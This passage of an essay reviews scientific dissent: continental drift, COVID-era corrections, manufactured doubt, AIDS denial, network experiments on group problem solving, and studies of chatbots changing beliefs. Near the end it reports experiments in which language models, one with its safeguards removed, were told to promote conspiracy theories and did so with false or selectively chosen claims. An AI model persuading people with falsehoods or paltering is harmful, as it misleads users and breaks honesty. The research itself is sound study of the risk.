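The neglect also did not necessarily cause a thirty-year delay. Doctors could not easily take fresh stomach tissue from living patients until flexible endoscopes spread in the 1970s, and nobody grew any bacterium of this family until 1968. Science-Based Medicine concludes that Warren and Marshall could hardly have made their discovery much sooner. That conclusion seems right about identifying the bacterium, but it does not excuse the refusal to test Elgaco.

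### Continental drift

Radomski and colleagues name continental drift as another of the few good theories that a field set aside. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He pointed to coastlines, rocks and fossils that match across the Atlantic. Geophysicists replied that nothing could push a continent through solid rock. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener suggested, from the tides and the Earth's rotation, were far too weak. Wegener also thought that Greenland was moving away from Europe by more than ten meters a year, when the true figure is about two centimeters.

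The South African geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on the theory. In 1923, with a grant from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, he went to South America to compare its rocks with those he had mapped at home, and found that they matched closely. His book *Our Wandering Continents* (1937) defended drift at a time when most American geologists dismissed it. By then the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a better mechanism, slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust, but few people had changed their minds. The lack of a mechanism cannot have been the only obstacle. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists also disliked Wegener's method, which they thought started from a conclusion and collected support for it.

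Opinion changed in the 1960s because of new data, most of it from people who had not set out to defend Wegener. Ships had mapped stripes of alternating magnetism on the Pacific floor, and nobody could explain them. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new seafloor forms at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outward, and records each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field. Two journals had rejected a paper by the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley that proposed the same idea. By 1966 surveys had found stripes that mirrored each other on either side of a ridge, and within a few years most Earth scientists accepted that continents move.

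Du Toit had died in 1948. His persistence did not win the argument, and the surveys would have taken place without him. But the stripes fit the pattern Feyerabend saw in Brownian motion, in which an oddity becomes evidence only once somebody has a rival theory to explain it. Du Toit helped keep such a theory available, and to do so he needed a grant and a publisher but not his colleagues' agreement.

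### Corrections during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, institutions issued corrections to millions of people, which no institution had done in Wegener's case. The clearest example is the WHO's tweet of March 28, 2020, which denied that the virus was airborne.

The WHO called airborne spread false, when a fair summary of the evidence available that day would have called it plausible but unproven. On March 17 American researchers had reported that the virus stayed infectious in a fine mist for three hours, the full length of their experiment. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State on March 10, one singer had apparently infected as many as 52 of the other 60, although newspapers reported this only the day after the tweet. The WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases that had reported no airborne transmission. But investigators who expect droplets may not look for infections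 across a room, so the analysis was weaker evidence than its size suggests.

The World Health Organization (WHO) gradually gave up this position. In November 2022 its departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said the WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much sooner, based on the evidence it had. In 2024 the WHO adopted new terms that no longer distinguish "droplets" from "aerosols" by size.

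The denial probably did little to delay research, since the aerosol scientists went on working and publishing. It did delay advice, especially on ventilation, in countries and hospitals that followed the WHO. But by mid-March 2020, Japan's expert advisers were already telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close conversation. Nobody knows how many infections the delay caused, since it is unclear how many governments would have followed better advice. Still, the comparison with Japan suggests that a mistaken correction does less damage where some authorities judge the evidence for themselves.

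In February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies, Facebook added the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made to the list of falsehoods it would remove. It dropped the rule on May 26, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin.

Much of the confusion came from treating two claims as one. An engineered virus would be man-made, but a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory would not. In March 2020 a group of virologists argued in *Nature Medicine* that the genome showed no sign of deliberate manipulation. This was fairly good evidence against engineering and much weaker evidence against an escape, although they thought any laboratory origin implausible. In May 2021 eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that natural and laboratory origins both remained viable. The question had become respectable without any decisive new evidence, and Facebook changed its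 rule less than two weeks later.

Facebook was wrong to treat the question of COVID-19's origin as settled, but the dissenters have not been proved right. In June 2025 an advisory group to the WHO reported that the available evidence favored spread from animals, and that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not supplied.

Facebook's rule lasted three and a half months and did not restrict anyone doing the research, so it probably caused little delay. China's control over early records and samples was a far greater obstacle. Some scientists later said they had avoided the subject because they did not want to be associated with President Trump, but that pressure began long before the rule. Still, Facebook had nearly three billion users, and its list depended partly on the WHO. When a platform or an AI assistant takes its facts from an authority, people who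 hear the same thing from both may think they have two independent sources.

### Manufactured doubt and AIDS denial

Industries have imitated useful dissent for profit. By the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 American tobacco companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, in which they questioned the evidence and promised to support research. They then funded research for decades. One of them, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". Much of the research was respectable work on other causes of disease, such as genes or asbestos. Its results could be true and still help the companies, because each additional cause made the case against cigarettes look less certain.

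In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway trace this strategy, and some of the same scientists, from tobacco to climate change. Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes later compared what the oil company ExxonMobil wrote for different readers. Of the documents that took a position, about 80% of internal papers and 83% of peer-reviewed articles acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12% of its paid newspaper columns did, while 81% expressed doubt. Unlike du Toit, who crossed an ocean to test a theory he believed, the company used these columns to defend doubts that its own scientists mostly did not share, without testing them.

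Sincere dissent can also kill people. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued from 1987 that HIV is harmless and that drugs, including those prescribed to treat AIDS, cause the disease. Other researchers answered him, and for some years the dispute did limited damage. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, appointed Duesberg and other doubters to an advisory panel on AIDS, alongside mainstream scientists. In a letter to world leaders, Mbeki compared the treatment of such dissenters to the burning of heretics. Meanwhile, his government obstructed the use of antiretroviral drugs.

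Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that this caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 and led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. They compared the number of people who got the drugs with the number a feasible program could have reached. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, used the faster program in one South African province as the standard and estimated about 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both figures depend on how quickly the country could have distributed the drugs, but the two methods give similar totals.

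Mill's argument does not support Mbeki's policy, though Mbeki's appeal to heretics resembles it. Mill's argument protects Duesberg's right to publish, but Mill also held that people may act on opinions that have survived every opportunity to refute them. By 2000, the view that HIV causes AIDS had survived more than a decade of open attack. Most of the deaths came from withholding treatment while the government entertained the debate.

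### Proposed criteria for harmful dissent

Philosophers have tried to say how the tobacco companies' dissent differs from Marshall's. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) ask when dissent harms knowledge itself. It may, for example, lead climate scientists to spend their time on objections they have already answered, avoid certain topics, or state their conclusions too timidly for fear of attack. Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions and hold that dissent that meets all of them is harmful in this sense.

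1. Wrongly rejecting the consensus would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards in its field.
3. The research accepts more risk to the public in order to reduce the risk to producers.
4. Those two risks fall largely on different people.

For example, producers face the risk that regulators will ban a harmless chemical, and the public faces the risk that they will leave a harmful one on sale. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt describes industry-funded tests of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that can act like the hormone estrogen. The researchers used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, so they were unlikely to find any harm. Such research meets both the second and third conditions.

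Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that neither these criteria nor others, such as bad faith, reliably identify harmful dissent in practice. Scientists disagree about what the standards of their field are, and good dissent sometimes attacks those standards. People also disagree about which consequences are severe and who should bear a risk. Critics who mistake good dissent for harmful dissent will discredit or silence someone the community needed.

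The historical cases mostly support this objection. Lykoudis sold an unapproved medicine with testimonials as his evidence, and if he had been wrong, his patients would have been harmed and he would still have kept their fees. He arguably meets all four conditions, even though he was right. The aerosol scientists met the standards of their own field but not the clinical standards that the WHO's advisers expected. Conversely, the tobacco companies' sound research on asbestos broke no standard, so the second condition does not cover it. The best evidence of the companies' intentions was in internal files, most of which became public only in the 1990s, forty years after the "Frank Statement".

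The criteria are still useful. They describe the bisphenol tests well, and a journal or regulator with access to the methods and funding can apply them. An AI assistant talking to a stranger has access to neither, so it could apply the criteria to the studies a user cites but not to the user.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather strengthen the public's reasons for trusting scientists, and have governments admit that many policy disputes are about values, than try to identify bad dissenters. Their approach addresses the mistaken belief, which both the tobacco companies and Mbeki encouraged, that a government must wait for unanimity before it acts, though it would not have stopped the companies from advertising.

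### The dissenters nobody remembers

Historians and philosophers did not choose these cases at random. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rejected views are right, the rate assumed earlier, and that people remember four of those five but only about two of the 95 wrong ones. Four of the six views they remember will be right, so anyone who judged from famous cases would conclude that rejected views are usually right, even though 95% are wrong.

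Lykoudis and Marshall both said that bacteria cause a chronic disease that medicine attributed to something else. Science-Based Medicine describes others who made similar claims. Early in the twentieth century, some psychiatrists decided that bacteria in the mouth cause insanity, and removed patients' teeth, tonsils and sometimes colons. More recently, the idea that bacteria cause hardened arteries led to a small industry of dubious treatments. Doctors have also long suspected that infections cause rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease, but have not found one that does. Yet medicine has been open to bacterial explanations. Since the 1970s, researchers have traced Lyme disease and Legionnaires' disease to bacteria, and medicine has accepted both findings.

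A second selection effect works in the opposite direction, because a mistaken consensus enters the history books only after somebody exposes it. If a community loses all its dissenters and never finds its error, the case looks the same as one in which the consensus was right. Historical cases can therefore show that a community neglected a good theory, and sometimes how, but not how often this happens or whether more tolerance would have done more good than harm.

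Cases that are still open avoid the problem of hindsight. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* (2026) argues that *H. pylori* does not cause ulcers and that doctors mistook an association for a cause. The treatment trials make this unlikely, since patients who took antibiotics rarely relapsed. But most infected people never get an ulcer, and researchers still have to explain why some do. If a medical student asks an AI assistant about the paper, the assistant should say that it is probably wrong, and can add what evidence would be needed to support it.

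## Experiments on dissent and communication in human groups

Experimenters can give many groups the same problem, change only who hears from whom, and count how many groups solve it. Nobody can run such a test on the 1950s to see whether more gastroenterologists would have looked for bacteria without Palmer's study. Around 1950, researchers at MIT put groups of three to five people in cubicles and had them pass notes through slots in the walls. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) recounts that groups with one central person did best when they only had to collect information in one place. When the task also required working on the information, groups without a central person did better, and the central people in the other groups often had more messages than they could handle.

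### Searching for the best solution

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers over several rounds. Each guess earned a score, and players saw their neighbors' guesses and scores. When the scores rose toward a single best number, groups did best if everyone saw everyone else's guesses and scores. When there were several peaks of different heights, groups did better in networks made up mostly of local cliques. People also tended to settle on the same solution even when another was equally good.

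In Derex and Boyd's (2016) *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, players mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus. Two of the 56 possible mixtures produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 to B2 and B3. The best remedies needed both A3 and B3, so players had to combine the two lines of work. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, in groups of six. In half the groups, everyone saw all the remedies after each of the 72 trials. The other groups were each split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies, except when someone occasionally moved between pairs.

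None of the 12 fully connected groups found both A3 and B3, although six found A3 and four found B3. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both. If the arrangement made no difference, all seven successes would fall in the partly connected groups by chance only about once in 440 experiments. Players usually copied a useful new ingredient within two trials, so a fully connected group soon followed a single path. Anyone who tried the other path had to accept a worse remedy for a while. These groups found their best remedy after 35 trials on average and did not improve on it in the second half of the experiment. Separation did not always produce variety, since all three pairs happened to follow the same path in three of the five partly connected groups that failed.

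Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, report the opposite result from 256 web experiments with groups of 16. Players drilled for oil on a hidden map with one high peak and many lower ones, the kind of problem on which slow communication was supposed to help. Groups that shared results did better than people searching alone, and groups with efficient networks, in which a discovery reaches everyone in fewer steps, did best.

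Later reviews describe this experiment in conflicting ways. Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, write that fully connected networks did best, while Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, call the findings inconclusive. The findings clearly favored efficient networks, but no group was fully connected. Every player in all eight networks had three neighbors, so each network had 24 links and only their arrangement differed. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed number of links works better when the paths between people are short. It did not test the finding from Zollman's simulations that adding links does harm.

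Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, varied the number of links between players. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and had them compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a set of variables. One problem offered 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models. In each round, players added a variable, removed one, or copied someone else's whole model. There were eight pairs of groups, seven with ten people per group and one with twenty. In one group of each pair, players could copy from anyone, though they saw only the four best models. In the other group, players saw only the models of their four nearest neighbors on a ring.

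The ring group found a better model than the fully connected group in all eight pairs. If the networks were equally good, one of them would win all eight only once in 128 experiments. The fully connected groups were well ahead after the first round, when 64% of their members copied the best model available, but none of these groups ever found the best possible model, while four of the ring groups did. People explored equally often in both networks, but the ring groups tried 36% more distinct models because their members were starting from different places.

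### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People per group | Did the number of links vary? | Could players try any solution at any time? | What did better on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Varied | Yes | Yes | Local cliques |
| Derex and Boyd | 6 | Yes | No, later steps needed earlier ones | Partial connection |
| Mason and Watts | 16 | No | Yes | Short paths |
| Brackbill and Centola | 10 or 20 | Yes | No, except by copying | Ring |

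Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to differences between the tasks. A player stuck on a low peak of the oil map could drill anywhere and might find the high one. In Derex and Boyd's task, a group that had gone far along path A could not reach B3 in one move. This is probably part of the explanation, but the number-guessing game also let players try anything at any time, and local cliques still helped there.

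Another possible explanation is that a group does best with few links, arranged so that news can still cross the network in a few steps. Sparse networks did better in every experiment in the table that varied the number of links. If this explanation is right, the results hardly conflict. It remains a guess, because no experiment in the table varied the number of links and the number of steps separately.

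The effect of network structure also depends on whom people copy. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, sparse networks did better when everyone copied the most successful person they could see, while efficient networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. Smaldino and colleagues explain that people who follow the second rule keep searching for themselves until several others have arrived at the same solution, so variety lasts longer. Real people seem to use a mixture of rules. *Learning along with others* reports that players imitated solutions that scored well, solutions that were common or becoming more common, and solutions that resembled their own. It also found that people did well in groups whose other members imitated often, so copying isn't always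 harmful.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, add that people can use a contact without copying her answer. In their simulation, an agent who collaborates keeps her own solution and asks neighbors with different skills what next steps they can see from it. When agents only copied, a line of 16 agents did better than a complete graph, and the best solution was worse than if they had all worked alone. When agents only collaborated, the complete graph did better, but the average member fell behind because good solutions did not spread.

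People can copy from an AI assistant or collaborate with it. A researcher is copying if she asks which theory is right and adopts the answer, and collaborating if she describes her own theory and asks what test to try next. In this model, a contact shared by everyone does no harm when people collaborate with it. An assistant that opens with a correction makes copying more likely, though it can go on to help with the user's own idea.

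### Estimates that people share

When people estimate a quantity, their errors partly cancel, so the average is often closer to the truth than most individual guesses. The relation is exact:

(error of the average)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the guesses.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 180. Their average is 110. The squared individual errors average 2,700 and the variance is 2,600. The difference, 100, is the squared error of the group's average. The three then discuss their guesses and revise them to 105, 110 and 115. The average individual error falls from about 43 to 10, but the group's average is still 110, so it is no more accurate than before. Someone who looked only at the range of guesses would now wrongly conclude that the truth lies between 105 and 115.

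Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found that learning about others' estimates made people's own estimates less varied without making the group's average more accurate. *Quantifying the effects of social influence* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2013) describes the design. The 144 participants answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and gave a new estimate in each of five rounds. Depending on the treatment, they learned nothing about the other estimates, saw the average, or saw all of them. With social information, the true value ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, and participants became more confident.

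The psychologist Simon Farrell replied the same year that the individual estimates had improved. Both descriptions can be true, as in the example of the three guesses. Such influence helps someone who only wants a good answer, but it harms anyone who uses the spread of opinion to judge how much is still uncertain, as a funder or a journalist might.

Some networks improve individual guesses without eliminating all the variety among them. Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson (2015) used the equation above to look for such networks. They compared a complete graph with a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few reach across the group. In two experiments, the small-world groups, whose communication was more restricted, were more accurate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that accuracy also depends on how much each person revises their guess.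 In their web experiments with 1,360 people, groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a meal. When everyone had the same number of neighbors, the group's average itself became more accurate, because people whose first guess was good tended to revise it less and so drew the others toward them.

### One person at the center

Becker and his colleagues also tested a star network. The groups moved toward the central person's first guess, whether or not this brought them closer to the truth. Suppose the group's average is again 110, the truth is 100, and everyone else moves halfway toward the central guess. A central guess of 150 moves the others' average to 130, and a guess of 90 moves it to 100. The guess of 90 is as far off as the group's average, but it helps because it errs in the opposite direction. A central person who shares the group's error cannot help in this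 way. An AI assistant that learned from the same books and articles as the experts it agrees with may share their errors.

Agranov and colleagues placed groups of 18 people in seven networks. A computer chose white or blue, and everyone received a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Players guessed the color, saw their neighbors' guesses, and guessed again until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. The majority of 18 such hints is right about 94% of the time, so groups that pooled their hints well would rarely have guessed wrong.

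The complete graph came closest to this. Networks with one person linked to everyone else did about as well when the hints were almost evenly split, but they hardly improved when a much larger share of the hints was correct. The people at the center were too slow to give up their own first guess, even when most of the group disagreed. The others were also too slow to follow the person at the center, who had seen everyone's guesses.

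The experimenters then repeated one of the networks without giving the central player a hint, and told all the players this. The change removed more than 70% of the errors among central players who had originally started in the minority. The other players also became more willing to follow the center. The central player did better with no opinion of their own to defend and when everyone knew they were reporting what others had seen.

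An assistant that corrects users is in nearly the opposite position, since it gives its own view. But that view normally rests on far more evidence than one hint, so people would often be right to follow it. The experiment suggests, more narrowly, that an assistant would be more useful as a hub if it could report that many users had independently described the same anomaly than if it corrected each of them separately.

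### Dissent in a group of three

Groups that meet face to face can lose information even though every member can talk to every other. For example, three people might be choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same four strengths of candidate A, and each knows a different weakness. All three know the same two weaknesses of candidate B, and each knows two different strengths. If every point counts equally, each person scores A at 3 and B at 0. When they pool what they know, A has four strengths and three weaknesses and scores 1, while B has six strengths and two weaknesses and scores 4. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. It resembles the earlier example of ten people who each had reason to doubt that a virus was airborne until they combined their observations.

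Groups rarely combine the information that their members hold separately. Smaldino and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in which students discussed candidates for an election. The students mostly talked about what everybody already knew, so the information that only one person had did not affect the choice.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement helps by giving 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference almost never chose the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences chose the best candidate significantly more often, even when all of those preferences were wrong. They did better still if one member already favored the best candidate. Groups with one dissenter did about as well as groups whose three members each had a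 different favorite.

This is the clearest experimental support for Mill's claim that a mistaken opinion can be worth hearing. The dissenters helped because disagreement made the groups discuss the candidates more thoroughly, which brought out facts that members would otherwise have kept to themselves. It also suggests how correction could do harm. If an assistant persuades all three members before the meeting that the same candidate is best, they may have nothing to argue about, and nobody will mention the facts the assistant never had.

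### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Organizations that lack dissenters sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not she believes what she says. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with three versions of the devil's advocate role. Groups that heard a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups that heard any of the devil's advocates. In a related study, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

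Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found a similar difference in 2002 among 201 employees and managers. People who had made a decision together tended to ask for further information that supported it. A devil's advocate did less to reduce this bias than a member who really preferred another option.

These results fit Mill's demand that people hear arguments from someone who believes them, but they do not show that devil's advocates are useless. A sincere dissenter may persist longer, take a personal risk that others notice, or know something the rest of the group does not. An appointed advocate usually has only the arguments, and the group can stop listening once she has presented them.

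An assistant that makes the case for a rejected view on request resembles a devil's advocate in most of these respects. The user knows that it will argue for either side, it risks nothing, and it stops when she closes the window. But it may have a better command of the best arguments than any colleague, and users who would resent a stubborn colleague may not resent an assistant. Nobody seems to have compared an AI system with a sincere human dissenter in the same group task, so it is not known whether the assistant's arguments open people's minds or only help them rehearse their own side.

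In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from one AI system and added a language model as devil's advocate, which argued against either the recommendation or the majority of the group. Advocates that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on AI only when they should. The study compared different kinds of AI advocate, so it doesn't show how well a person who sincerely disagreed would have done.

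### AI systems as members of the group

A few experiments have put AI systems into the networks. In 2024, Atsushi Ueshima, Matthew Jones and Nicholas Christakis had groups of 15 people search 20,000 nouns for the one with the highest score, and added two simple bots to some groups. Bots that passed on the noun most similar to what their neighbors had already found improved the search when the problem was fairly easy. This matches the human results, in which convergence does little harm on easy problems.

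Shota Shiiku and colleagues (2025) placed people and language models on a five-by-five grid, where they repeatedly chose, rewrote and passed on short stories. AI-only networks produced the most varied stories at first, but networks that mixed people and AI later produced more varied ones. AI members thus do not always make a group more uniform. However, these systems were writing fiction, and nobody asked them to tell the other members which story was right.

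### What short experiments leave out

Most of these tasks took less than an hour and had an answer that the experimenters knew. Players in the search games saw the true value of each solution at once, whereas researchers often cannot tell for years whether an approach has worked. Players also had little to lose from a wrong guess. Brackbill and Centola paid at most $10, and no jobs, grants or patients were at stake. Outside the laboratory, fear might make dissent rarer, or the prospect of building a career on an unpopular theory might make it more stubborn.

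Everyone in the experiments also took part in the search, unlike most people who ask an assistant about a disputed claim. Even for researchers, the timescale is hard to apply. A group in the data competition could recover from a bad start within its 15 rounds, but 15 rounds of ulcer trials that each needed a year of follow-up would take 15 years.

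## Experiments in which AI changes people's beliefs

The most direct tests of whether AI correction changes minds pair one person with one chatbot, without a group. Most of them build on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the source of the earlier figure of a drop of about a fifth in conspiracy belief. Americans described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered 2,190 people, all of whom had given a rating of at least 50.

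In the first of two experiments, a randomly chosen 60% of the participants discussed their theory with the model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The model was given their evidence and instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The rest talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

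In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. As a share of initial belief, it fell by 21% and 19% in the groups that discussed the theory, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. Participants in the first experiment answered again after ten days and two months, and their belief had not significantly changed. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

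This is a large effect for such a short conversation, but most people remained believers. In the first experiment, only 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up with confidence below 50. A drop in confidence from 80 to 63 changes the odds from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. A single observation would do the same if it were a little over twice as likely when the theory is false as when it is true.

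In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added spurious rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people and still show that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20% and that the fall lasted for two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments.

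Other researchers have extended the method to harder cases. Rabb and colleagues found that debunking antisemitic theories also improved attitudes toward Jews among participants who initially viewed them unfavorably. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging. Early debunking is useful against rumors, but official accounts have also had the least testing at that stage.

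### What makes a correction persuasive

People might accept a correction from a chatbot because they regard it as impartial, or because giving in to a machine doesn't embarrass them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, and varied whether the model wrote in a humanlike style. Neither change made a significant difference. Among participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, and only 21% suspected an AI.

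*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reaches the slightly different conclusion that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI". Both results are evidence against the idea that people defer to machines just because they are machines.

The content of the messages seems to matter more. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied features of the dialogue across eight groups with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. Boissin and colleagues attribute the effect to the facts and evidence the model supplies, and think a human expert who could produce the same facts as calmly would do as well. Few experts could do this, since the model has to answer whatever evidence a stranger brings up.

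This is reassuring because it means that people change their minds in response to reasons. But most of them cannot check those reasons during the conversation.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If apparent evidence is what persuades people, false evidence might work as well as true evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (first released in January 2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so their belief could rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief, in points on the same 0-to-100 scale.

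| Model | After it argued for the theory | After it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the two directions is not statistically significant. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. Participants also rated the models that argued for conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than those that argued against them.

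Debunking produced more large shifts in belief, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the researchers told the second group that the model had misled them, and another conversation rebutted its false claims, belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. Their belief rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. Learning that the model had lied may have contributed as much to these drops as the rebuttals did.

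The accuracy rule in the third row was an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In conversations that promoted a theory, it cut the share of clearly false claims from 23% to 6% and the persuasive effect by nearly two-thirds. One reason for the smaller effect is that in about 15% of these conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. Even when the model argued for the theory as instructed, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

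The remaining effect came mostly from true statements that the model chose selectively or presented out of context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and it could work equally well against a sound minority view. An assistant could mention accurate facts that favor the consensus and leave out the anomalies that dissenters care about.

When told to promote a conspiracy theory in the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, unlike the other models, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Whether an assistant spreads falsehoods on request therefore depends on its developer's choices.

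### Answers to ordinary questions

In all these experiments, researchers instructed the model to persuade, but people usually consult a chatbot to learn something. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, working at the UK AI Security Institute, studied this more ordinary use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They surveyed 2,499 people just after the British general election of July 2024 and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice.

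They then ran randomized trials with 2,858 people in all. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of these topics, and rated the statements again. In the first trial, some used a chatbot and others an internet search engine. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20.

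A second trial found no difference between a standard chatbot and versions instructed to flatter the user or argue for one side. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, but the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so movements toward and away from the truth could have canceled out in the average. Participants were also researching a topic, which may have made them less willing to accept one side's case.

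A chatbot seems to correct an individual's errors about as well as a search engine does. Any harm to the search for truth would therefore have to come from what many users share, such as getting the same answer when a search engine would have led them to different pages.

An answer can also influence people without contradicting them. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read about two little-known events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing and emphasis. The researchers then scored readers' opinions on related issues from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average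 was 3.47 for people who read Wikipedia and 3.57 for people who read GPT-4o's summaries.

That difference is only 2.5% of the scale's range, and the events were obscure, with few readers holding firm opinions about them. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, expected that famous events would have shown no effect. Small shifts could add up over many questions, but nobody has measured whether they do.

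These studies differ in whether participants asked for the correction. Correction is solicited when a user asks whether a claim is true, and unprompted when the assistant corrects a belief the user mentioned while asking for something else. Participants in the British trials were looking for information, so the correction they received was close to solicited. Participants in the debunking experiments had not asked for a rebuttal, but they had written out their beliefs for a researcher and agreed to a conversation.

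None of these experiments tests a correction that arrives in the middle of an answer about something else. Such a correction might have less effect than a long debate, because it is brief and OpenAI instructs its assistants not to try to persuade. It might also have more effect, because the user isn't expecting an argument. The experiments also can't show who would seek out a debate with an AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many committed believers would, and even in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which paid participants, more than 40% dropped out.

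### When the consensus is disputed or wrong

Nearly all the beliefs in the debunking experiments were false. In the four experiments in which AI argued both for and against conspiracy theories, an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The experiments therefore show that AI correction works when the consensus is right, but only a few unusual cases provide evidence of what it does when the consensus is wrong.

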